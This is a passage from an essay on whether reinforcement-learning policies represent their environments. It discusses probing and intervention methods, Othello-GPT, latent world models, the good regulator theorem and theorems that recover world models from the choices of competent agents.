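where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ is a discount on later reward. Take a fully observable corridor in which one step leads to the junction and the correct turn earns 1. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, γ is 1, and each update covers half the error. After the first success, the estimate for the turn rises to ½. On the next attempt, the step before it has an error of 0 + ½ − 0, so its estimate rises to ¼, although that step has never earned anything itself. The agent comes to take the step because of what it makes possible later.

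Monte Carlo control, an even simpler model-free method, averages the total reward that followed each action in each state, without recording which states the actions led to. Butlin considers this enough for agency. Minimal agency therefore doesn't require a world model in either sense, and showing that a policy has goals would not show that it represents how its environment works.

Other reinforcement learners do have such knowledge. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that stores one table of the state expected after each action in each state and another of the reward expected in each state. R-Max calculates the consequences of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins carrying out the best one. Its first table represents the environment as plainly as a road map does. So the argument from tables in the previous section works only for tables that list nothing but actions.

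In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that search forward with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher bar for agency itself, and holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. A simple policy that passes Butlin's test would presumably not meet this bar.

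If engineers train one network by reinforcement learning and a second to copy its actions from labelled examples, Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its learning was sensitive to consequences. Learning history also matters in Dretske's theory. If a third network got a trained network's weights by chance, its states would represent nothing on that theory, because it would have no learning history. Yet it would behave exactly like the trained network. Anyone who grounds content in history must therefore accept that content adds nothing to predictions about a network whose weights are already known, though it can still explain how the network came to have weights that work.

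### How much a policy might know

Informational claims differ in strength. The weakest is that a policy tracks the present state of its environment, including parts missing from its current observation. The bit in the corridor is a minimal example. A stronger claim is that the policy also stores how actions change that state, for instance that a certain key opens a certain door. The strongest is that it uses this information to simulate possible futures before it acts. Simulation requires the stored information, but a policy could have that information without ever simulating anything.

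The evidence from rats varies in strength too. Rats that go to the correct arm of a maze from a new starting point must keep track of where they are in relation to the food. Salt-deprived rats that press harder for sodium have learned what an action leads to. Simulation is harder to establish. Dolan and Dayan report that rats sometimes hesitate at a choice point and look back and forth between the options. Rats that do this more learn better, and the behaviour becomes rarer with practice. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, are also active at choice points in a way that is consistent with the rat internally exploring the paths ahead.

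Dolan and Dayan associate such search with model-based reinforcement learning, and habits with model-free learning. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make a food unpalatable and then test whether the animal still works for it when no food arrives. An animal that acts from habit continues, because its past rewards fixed the response. It isn't using knowledge of what the action now brings, but it may still track where the lever is and whether the light is on. A habit in this sense is therefore compatible with the weakest informational claim.

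### Information is cheap

Even if the hidden state tracks the environment, an opponent can object that carrying information is too common to amount to representation. Every link in a causal chain carries some information about the links before it. An agent with a perfect policy in the corridor always ends up in the arm with the reward, so its final position carries one bit about the layout, as much as its hidden state did. But nobody would say that the agent's position represents the layout. Rusanen and colleagues themselves cite the philosopher William Ramsey's remark that mere causal relations do not represent.

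Dretske, Millikan and Shea reply that a state has content only if the information it carries also helps explain the policy's success. The hidden state carries the information in time to guide the turn, and the policy succeeds because of that correlation, whereas the final position carries it too late. If the cues were shuffled so that they no longer matched the layout, the network would still carry the same bit to the junction, but it would turn correctly only half the time.

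This reply excludes many cases, but it may still include more than a defender of representation would like. The signal that turns the agent left also correlates with the layout and contributes to success because of that correlation. Every stage between the cue and the turn seems to qualify. Millikan can accept this and say that the early stages are mostly descriptive, the late ones mostly directive, and many in between are both. But then "reward on the left, turn left" is close to the relay claim that the bit is an effect of the cue and produces a left turn.

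For a policy that has learned one corridor, I doubt that much disagreement remains, and the two accounts predict the same behaviour.

Both views predict a left turn when the designer reroutes the corridor, because a state that describes only by directing action does not use the direction of travel. They still differ over whether the bit can be false, but no experiment on this policy would settle that.

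The accounts differ when a policy can use the same fact for different actions. In an arena with four starting points and four possible reward locations, a policy made only of pushmi-pullyu states would need a separate state for each of the sixteen pairings, and would have to learn each from its own rewards. A policy with separate states for the reward's location and the agent's location would need only eight, along with a general way to combine them. If a policy trained on twelve of the pairings also went straight to the reward in the other four, its states for the reward's location would be functioning as descriptions, because no reward had linked them to the movements those four pairings require.

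## What would count as a representation, and how to test for one

Behaviour on new routes is useful evidence but doesn't settle whether a policy represents its environment, so researchers also look inside the network and change what they find there. This helps them decide between a representation and mere dispositions to act only if they have specified beforehand what a representation of the environment would look like.

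### A simplified world inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by cutting a network in two. Call the network's input X, its output Y and the whole computation f. Any middle layer, with activations Z, divides the computation into two stages:

f = f₂ ∘ f₁

The first stage, f₁, turns the input into the activations Z, and the second, f₂, turns Z into the output. The input comes from a world, W, through an observation function α, such as a camera.

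Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room with all its detail, and a much simpler world, M, consists of positions on a floor plan. Let φ be the function that takes the real room and gives the robot's position on the plan. The activations Z contain a world model if some function g recovers that position from them:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

We can then find the robot's position in two ways. We can look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan, or we can run the camera and the first stage of the network and apply g to the activations. If the two answers agree, or nearly agree, the network has a world model at that layer.

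Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise every network would qualify, because one could pick any g and define M as its output. A complicated g might also compute the robot's position itself, from information the network had only passed along. Researchers therefore usually require g to be linear (a weighted sum of activations) and φ to be something a person can understand.

In the corridor, W is the maze with the agent in it, Z is the hidden state at the junction, and M has only two members, "reward north" and "reward south". The remembered bit is enough to tell which one is correct, so the policy meets the basic definition. It does less well on the further conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add to exclude trivial cases.

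They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function recovers M from the input. Whether the bit passes depends on what counts as the input. It passes if the input is the observation at the junction, which is the same in both layouts, so no function could recover the layout from it. It fails if the input is the complete history of observations, because the history includes the cue and a linear function could copy the two cue digits. In that case, the policy has stored a fact without computing anything new. The same problem affects harder tasks, because for many physical systems a long enough run of partial readings contains the full state. A network that seems to have reconstructed such a system may only have stored its inputs.

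They call a world model "emergent" if no simple function recovers M from the output. For example, a network trained to judge whether a text is favourable will unsurprisingly contain information about favourableness one layer before its output. The corridor policy fails this condition at the junction, where its turn reveals the layout. Halfway down the corridor it passes, at least for its current output, because the agent walks forward in both layouts. But its later turn matches the layout perfectly, so an observer could learn everything the bit reveals about the maze by waiting for the turn.

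A world model is "causal" if the second stage depends on it. If one part of a layer held a perfect floor plan but another part alone determined the output, the plan would not be causal. In large systems, M is unlikely to determine the whole output, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that it determine some aspect of the output that varies. Their example is a 2017 network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. When researchers fixed this neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The corridor bit is clearly causal, because it determines the turn.

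The corridor policy therefore has a causal world model, but a fairly trivial one.

None of these conditions requires information about what actions do, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave to later work. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a condition that does. Let T(s, a) be the environment state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let r(s) be the system's internal state when the environment is in s. The system needs an internal update U such that

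U(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a))

In other words, predicting the result of an action internally must lead to the same internal state as taking the action and observing the result. They also require different environment states to produce different internal states. Their condition is for systems whose designers built in a component that makes such predictions. To apply it to a model-free policy, a researcher would first have to find something in the network that does the job of U.

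### Use, error and more than one purpose

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation, drawing on theories of content such as Millikan's and Shea's. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond roughly to the function g and the causal condition, while the third is an additional requirement.

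Harding describes an experiment that tests for misrepresentation. A language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and its activations might be representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activations so that they indicate a noun, leaving everything else the same. If the model now accepts the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word. The same test works in the corridor. If noise has flipped the bit, restoring it should make the agent turn the correct way.

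*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats this criterion as redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of the tests for representation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The criterion also doesn't separate the two accounts in the corridor, because a defender of the relay claim can say that restoring the bit primed the correct turn again.

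In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it functions as one inside the system. A state does not meet this requirement if it only acts as a relay, reliably responding to some condition and then triggering a response, like the firing pin in a gun. Ramsey is more favourable to maps and models, which a system can consult in place of the things they represent.

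In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses the term "decoupled representations" for states that track some feature of the world without having the function of controlling one particular behaviour. A cockroach that runs from a puff of air needs only a link from the puff to running. Someone who knows where the river is can use that same knowledge to go there to drink, avoid it during a flood, or tell a visitor how to find it, depending on her goal.

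Harding's criteria do not require decoupling, because she defines representation relative to a single task. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general, so they explain less. The objection has some force for the corridor, because calling a bit a representation adds least to an explanation when the bit matters in only one task.

### How to train a probe

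The usual way to look for g is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a given fact from a network's activations. For the corridor, a researcher would run the trained policy for a thousand episodes, record the hidden state at step five of each, and label each record with the layout. If the hidden state h has 128 numbers, a linear probe has 128 weights w and a constant b, and predicts "north" when w·h + b is above zero. The researcher fits w and b on most of the episodes, keeping the policy's own weights fixed, and tests the probe on the rest.

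Training makes the probe's loss as small as possible. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the true layout. Harding uses this to put a number on the information criterion. The information that the hidden state carries about the layout is at least

H(layout) − loss

where H(layout) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the hidden state. With two equally likely layouts this is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits means that the hidden state carries at least 0.8 bits. If the probe succeeds, the fact is decodable, which means that a probe can read it, whether or not the policy uses it.

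### What can mislead a probe

High accuracy can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the others. If the reward were in the north arm in 95 per cent of episodes, a probe that always predicted "north" would be 95 per cent accurate. One remedy is to compare the probe's accuracy with that of the best constant guess. Another is to calculate an F1 score for the rare case, which combines the share of the probe's rare-case predictions that are correct with the share of actual rare cases that it identifies. The score is zero if the probe never correctly identifies a rare case.

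The fact may also have been easy to read from the input, which a researcher can check by training the same kind of probe on the observations alone. In the fully observable corridor, where the cue stays visible, that probe would score 100 per cent.

Even an untrained network passes on much of its input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that probes can read significant information from networks with random weights, so a probe's score on a trained network means little without a score on an untrained one for comparison. The corridor is an extreme case. If the simulator has no noise, only two hidden states are possible at any given step, one for each cue. An untrained recurrent network usually leaves at least a small difference between them, and a linear probe can separate any two distinct points, so the probe could score 100 per cent on a network that turns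 at random. To show that training made a difference, the researcher would have to measure how far apart the two states are, or how well a probe can still separate them after noise is added.

The probe might also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, a language network of the time, and probes for parts of speech. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer scored almost the same on parts of speech, 97.3 per cent, but it scored 92.8 per cent on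 the control task, a selectivity of 4.5.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels in a control task can make it fairly trivial and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the network has random weights, so this accuracy reflects the network as well as the probe. Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks and selectivity as a baseline for probes. Control tasks also need many different items to label. With only two cues, random labels either reproduce the real task, possibly with the names swapped, or give both cues the same label, and neither makes a useful control. A researcher studying policies could instead give random labels to a thousand different mazes.

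Belinkov also describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where a particular property did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to decode that property from the networks, so a decodable property may be a by-product that the network never uses.

The most important problem in probing policies is that the fact may be correlated with the action. At the junction, a probe that seems to detect "reward north" may be detecting "about to turn left". A researcher can check whether a probe on the policy's output does equally well, or test the original probe only at steps where the policy acts the same way in both layouts. At step five the agent walks forward whichever cue it saw, so its current action cannot explain the probe's success. The turn it has stored for later still can, and no probe on this policy could rule that out, because the later turn always matches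 the layout.

### Changing the activations

An intervention changes a network's activations to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the corridor, the researcher could average the hidden states at step five after each cue and subtract one average from the other. The difference, d, is a direction in the space of activations. Adding d to the hidden state of an agent that saw the south cue,

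h′ = h + d

should make it resemble the hidden state of an agent that saw the north cue. If the agent then turns left instead of right, the policy uses the bit. Moving the hidden state to the midpoint between the averages should erase the bit, and the success rate should fall to about half.

Any large enough change to a network will disturb its behaviour, so researchers compare the effect of a change along d with the effects of changes of the same size in random directions. In a space of 128 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with d by about 1/√128, or 9 per cent, so most random changes should leave the turn unchanged. If they reversed it as often as the change along d did, the experiment would show only that the network is fragile.

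Harding adds that the change should leave other information intact. The same hidden state may also carry a count of the steps so far, and if d disturbed it, the agent might turn because the count changed. Probes for other properties should therefore produce nearly the same outputs before and after the change. She also requires that behaviour change "in an expected way". Suppose a language model gives 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are" after a singular subject. Erasing the information about number should bring both to about 50 per cent. If the model switches to "was" instead, it may perform worse, but this isn't evidence that it had used the information about number.

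These controls can show that the bit, rather than a side effect of changing it, causes the turn, but not what the bit stands for. In the corridor, the intervention has the same effect whether d means "reward north" or "turn left".

### Othello-GPT

The best-known combination of probes and interventions comes from a network that learned to predict moves in Othello and never received a reward. In this game, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc that traps opposing discs in a line flips them to its own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Its only input was the names of the squares played, and it had to predict a legal next move, not a good one. Its top choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They also tried removing every game with a particular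 opening move from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 per cent, which memorised games could not explain.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. When the researchers changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board.

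Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because their labels were wrong. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding the matching direction to the activations changed a square's owner. After this change, the network's list of legal moves had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the correct list for the altered board, against 2.72 without the change. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

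A probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the fact in the wrong form. For example, a policy that approaches a maze junction from both sides might store "reward on the left" rather than "reward in the north arm". A linear probe for "north" could then fail even though the policy represents where the reward is.

Othello-GPT is a harder case for the relay claim than the corridor. Who owns a square affects whether many different moves are legal, and the effect depends on the surrounding discs, so no single response goes with "this square is mine". But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network had often worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it uses simpler rules as well as the board when few squares are empty. Changing the board still changed its moves in these late positions, which suggests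 that it uses both.

### Information that a system cannot use well

Even if a probe passes every control, the system may not be able to act well on what the probe reads. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* with PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position. Their systems plan with a learned model. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates how each action will change the list. The planner tries many sequences of actions in this model and ranks them by how close they end, in straight-line distance, to the encoded image of the goal.

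Wang and colleagues trained four versions that differed only in their additional training objectives. They then used linear probes to read quantities including the positions of the agent and the block, and scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect.

| Version | Probe score (R²) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 49.3% |
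| Also trained to infer actions from their effects | 0.89 | 64.0% |
| With four additional objectives | 0.89 | 71.3% |
| Also trained to infer actions from their effects and from the goal | 0.90 | 92.7% |

Probes could recover the state about equally well from all four versions. But the planner compared distances between encodings instead of using a probe, and an encoding can contain the block's exact position while placing a bad outcome closer to the goal than a good one. Wang and colleagues ranked random plans by the planner's distance and by their actual results. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.28 for the baseline and 0.41 to 0.42 for the other three versions. The closer match probably explains part of the improvement over the baseline, but not why those three versions differed so much from one another.

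The study is limited as evidence about policies because its systems plan with a model that their designers built in, and they were not trained with reward. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once, for a single pass through the data. With longer training, the best version reached 98.7 per cent and the baseline 96, so the large gap after one pass was mostly due to differences in learning speed. A low probe score did coincide with failure in a fifth version, which lacked a term that keeps the encodings varied. The probe did worse than guessing the average, and the success rate was 2 per cent.

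Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider distinguish information about the current state from the ability to predict what actions will do. In one test, a planner controls a cart with a pole attached and uses the true simulator to predict the results of its actions. When they add noise to the predictions but not to the description of the current state, the reward falls, but probes still recover the state perfectly, with an R² of 1. They also find that two model-based agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, can earn high rewards although their internal predictions are inaccurate even a few steps ahead. So neither a probe for the current state nor a high reward can show that a system can predict how its actions will change that state.

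### A second use for the same bit

To tell the two accounts apart in the corridor, an experimenter has to test whether the policy can use the remembered bit for something it was never rewarded for in training. The policy must also have the other skills the test requires. Otherwise, a failure would be little evidence that it lacks a representation.

Suppose training mixes two kinds of episode. In one, the agent sees the cue, loses sight of it, and walks east to the junction, where north is on its left. In the other, the agent starts at the junction facing west, with north on its right and the cue still in view. The policy learns to use a remembered cue when heading east and a visible cue when heading west, but never has to use a remembered cue when heading west. The experimenter then fixes the weights and builds a new corridor that looks the same as the old one until after the cue is out of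 sight, then curves so that the agent reaches the junction heading west.

Up to the curve, the policy receives the same observations as in training, so its hidden state is also the same. As in the earlier rerouted corridor, after a north cue the agent should almost always turn left if the bit is a primed turn, and right if the bit stands for the reward's location. If the agent turns left and right about equally often, perhaps because the curve disrupted its memory, the result would support neither account.

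The experimenter can also intervene by adding the direction d from eastbound episodes to the hidden state of an agent that saw the south cue, just before it reaches the junction. When the agent is heading east, both accounts predict a left turn. When it is heading west, the primed-turn account still predicts left, but the stored-fact account predicts right, which leads to the same place as the left turn when heading east.

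Changing the agent's goal would come closer to what Sterelny has in mind. The experimenter could add a red light at the junction to signal that the agent should avoid the arm it would normally seek, and train the policy with the light only on trials where the cue is visible. If the policy also obeyed the light when it had to remember the cue, it would be using the same stored bit for two opposite goals.

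A defender of the reflexive account could reply that the remembered bit may recreate the internal state that a visible cue produces, so that all the responses the policy learned to visible cues follow automatically. This is close to how Hull explained apparent expectations in rats. Such a network may well work this way, but a defender who gives this reply concedes most of what was in dispute, because the policy would have a state that takes the place of an absent cue and leads to different actions depending on the situation. This is roughly what Ramsey and Sterelny require of a representation. The remaining disagreement would be over whether the state stands for the cue or for the location of the reward, and whether any such state has content at all.

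Even after this training, a wrong turn would not prove that the fact was missing, because the network may store a remembered cue in one form and process a visible cue in another.

The table gives the predictions for the corridor policy. It takes the reflexive account in its more defensible form, the relay claim.

| Test | Reflexive account: the bit primes a turn | Informational account: the bit stands for the reward's location |
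|---|---|---|
| Probe the hidden state for the layout | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Probe only the current observation, after the cue has gone | Chance | Chance |
| Probe an untrained network's hidden state | May succeed | May succeed |
| Read the layout from the turn at the junction | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Erase the bit | Success falls to about half | Success falls to about half |
| Flip the bit, heading east | Turn reverses | Turn reverses |
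| Make an equally large change in a random direction | Turn rarely changes | Turn rarely changes |
| Restore a bit that noise has flipped | Turn becomes correct | Turn becomes correct |
| Remembered north cue, heading west | Turns left, into the south arm | Turns right, into the north arm |
| Change the bit from south to north, heading west | Turns left | Turns right |
| Remembered cue, with a red light at the junction | Turns as if there were no light | Avoids the arm it would normally seek |

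## Whether success alone proves that an agent has a model of its environment

Probes and interventions take work, and each result applies to only one network. If good performance could be proved to require a world model, the proof would cover every successful agent without anyone having to look inside it. Researchers have been trying to prove this since 1970. They have proved theorems, but the definition of a model and its location vary considerably from one theorem to another.

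### Every good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that controlling anything well, from airport traffic to body temperature, requires building a model of it. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must form a model of its environment as it learns.

In their set-up, a system is in some state s, the regulator responds with r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

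H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the response with the more common one would make the outcomes more unequal in frequency, which lowers their entropy. This is impossible, because an optimal regulator already minimizes that entropy. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use one of them and remain optimal. The simplest optimal regulator does this, with a fixed response to each state, r = h(s). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

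This is a very weak notion of a model. In the corridor, a policy that always turns towards the reward and one that always turns away would both qualify, since their outcomes are equally predictable. If one action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes that action also qualifies.

The theorem's premises are also too narrow. John Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. The proof does not cover "every" good regulator either. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators, which they call "unnecessarily complex", respond at random and are not models. They also remark that "model" can be defined in so many ways that one could seemingly make their title true just by choosing a suitable definition.

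*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model is an observer's interpretation. The paper treats the agent and its environment as two connected deterministic machines. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable, for instance those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set R of acceptable combinations that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with it. Sensor readings update the belief by changing the internal state.

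Such a belief can be trivial. For example, a device with only one internal state would always "believe" that the environment is in some state that R allows. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots can succeed with no apparent model. They also say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. A defender of the reflexive account could accept all of this.

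### What an agent has to remember

When an agent can't see the whole state, it has to rely on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. Histories keep growing, so a shorter summary that loses nothing important would be useful.

The belief state is such a summary. Let b(s) be the probability that the environment is in state s, given the history. Take any plan for the rest of the episode, including how the agent would respond to later observations, and let V(s) be the plan's expected return if the environment is now in s. Given the history, the plan's expected return is

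Σ b(s) V(s)

The history affects this sum only through b. If two histories lead to the same belief state, the same plan is best after both, so an agent that knows its belief state can forget the history and still act optimally. After taking action a and observing o, it can calculate the next belief state from the current one:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This calculation uses the probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which describe how actions change the environment. The result shows that a belief state is enough for optimal action, but not that an agent has to calculate one. If optimal action did require this calculation, every optimal agent would need a world model in both senses of the term.

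Suppose the cue in the corridor is right 90 per cent of the time when it is bright and 60 per cent when it is dim. After the cue, the probability that the reward is in the north arm is 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.1, so there are four possible belief states. The best turn depends only on whether this probability is above ½, which the agent can store in one bit.

The junction could also have an exit that is open in some episodes and gives a guaranteed reward of 0.7, compared with 1 for a correct turn. When the exit is open, the agent should ignore it after a bright cue, because turning has an expected reward of 0.9, and take it after a dim one. When the exit is closed, the agent has to choose a turn even after a dim cue. It doesn't know in advance whether the exit will be open, so it now has to distinguish all four cases.

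Wentworth proves that, under certain conditions, the contents of an agent's memory must correspond exactly to its belief state. He assumes that the agent acts optimally, that some information arrives before the agent needs it, and that the agent's memory holds as little information as possible. He also assumes that later information determines which decision the agent faces, and that any two different belief states call for different choices in at least one of these decisions.

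Trained policies rarely meet these conditions. They are seldom exactly optimal, and ordinary training does not penalize memory use, so a policy could keep the raw observations and never summarize them. The correspondence can also be shallow. In the example, the agent's four memories could be copies of the four cues, which would match the four belief states perfectly even though the agent had never calculated a probability.

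### Recovering the dynamics from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with limited error. Such a model describes the effects of actions, not the environment's present state.

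A simple goal is to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal consists of several sequences of simple goals, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

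The agent receives the goal as an input, and its policy always gives one definite action. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about its design or training, only that it is competent. For every goal up to depth n, they require that

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy succeeds)

In the regret bound, δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

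The theorem states that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability. For n greater than 1, and writing P for the true value, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals. If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent must handle goals of depth 183 to guarantee an error of at most 0.05, and an agent with δ = 0.9 must handle goals of depth 1,821. For rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability, so a competent agent may model them poorly.

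### Twenty pushes at a door

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's environment contains a sticky door that opens on 35 per cent of pushes, and an investigator wants to find this number from the robot's choices alone. She gives it a composite goal with two alternatives. Both require the robot to push the door 20 times, walking back to it after each push. One alternative succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and the other if it opens more than k times. The alternatives begin with different actions, so she can tell from the robot's first move which one it has chosen.

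The robot can do nothing to make the door open more or less often, so its best chance of success follows from the binomial distribution:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Choice of an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | At most 8 |

The investigator raises k one step at a time until the robot first chooses "at most k", which here happens at k = 7. The estimate is then (k − ½)/20 = 0.325, close to the true value of 0.35. She can recover the complete dynamics by repeating this for every state, action and result.

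An imperfect robot may choose the worse alternative only when the two are close. With δ = 0.2, it may do so only if the worse one is at least 80 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. The worse one is 71 per cent as likely at k = 6 and 66 per cent at k = 7, so this robot must choose correctly at both values and also switch at 7. With δ = 0.4, the threshold falls to 60 per cent, so the robot could choose wrongly at either value. The switch could then come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could range from 0.275 to 0.375.

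Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the regret bound. But the agents had been built to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent known to have one, but it does not test whether a model-free policy has one.

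### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

Success does not prove that an agent has a model of its environment if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for every goal it could reach in a single step, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired result. If it pushes a door rather than pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 35 per cent for pushing and 10 per cent for pulling, or 90 and 80. Longer goals reveal the probabilities because the agent has to judge the same uncertain event against different thresholds.

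Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. A limit is necessary because a robot that flips a coin at every bet meets the regret bound with δ = ½ while knowing nothing about the door. It has an even chance of picking the alternative that turns out right, so it succeeds half the time whatever k is, which is at least half the best possible rate.

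Below this limit, random choices still reveal the dynamics, but less precisely. With δ = 0.2, a random policy has to favour the better alternative only if that alternative's chance of success is above 0.625. In the table, the robot could therefore favour either alternative at k = 6 and k = 7, where a deterministic robot with the same failure rate would have to choose correctly. The estimate for the door could then be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

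Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose an optimal robot would rather bet on the door staying shut for two pushes than on its opening at the next push. If p is the probability that a push opens the door, then (1 − p)² is at least p, so p is at most about 0.382. If the robot would also rather bet on one opening than on three failures in a row, p is at least about 0.318. These two choices narrow p to a range about 0.06 wide.

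He also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state, including those to which every state looks the same. The bets have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door 20 times. Wandering is therefore an optimal way to carry out either alternative, and the robot needs knowledge only to choose its first move.

An agent can meet the conditions of Cifuentes's theorem without keeping track of where it is. It can even achieve a goal without being able to tell, because the goals refer to the real states and not to what the agent observes. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations and all states looked alike, an agent could be optimal without knowing the dynamics. He adds that a penalty for taking time might make the theorem false. His result is about knowledge of what actions do, and it gives no reason to think that agents maintain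 belief states.

### Where the model is

The investigator at the door never looks inside the robot. She calculates 0.325 herself by comparing the answers the robot gives to a series of separate questions. The theorem shows that the environment's dynamics can be worked out from the policy's dispositions taken together, but not that any internal state encodes those dynamics.

An agent could meet the regret bound on every goal that the proof needs by using a lookup table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 20 values of k for each transition, 40,000 entries giving first moves would cover all the bets, and 400 more would give directions from any state to any other. The investigator could recover the dynamics from the agent's choices, yet no entry contains a probability, and the agent consults only one entry for each bet.

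A defender of the reflexive account can therefore accept the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model. They add that this neither establishes that the agent uses the model to plan nor supports deeper claims about what the agent knows.

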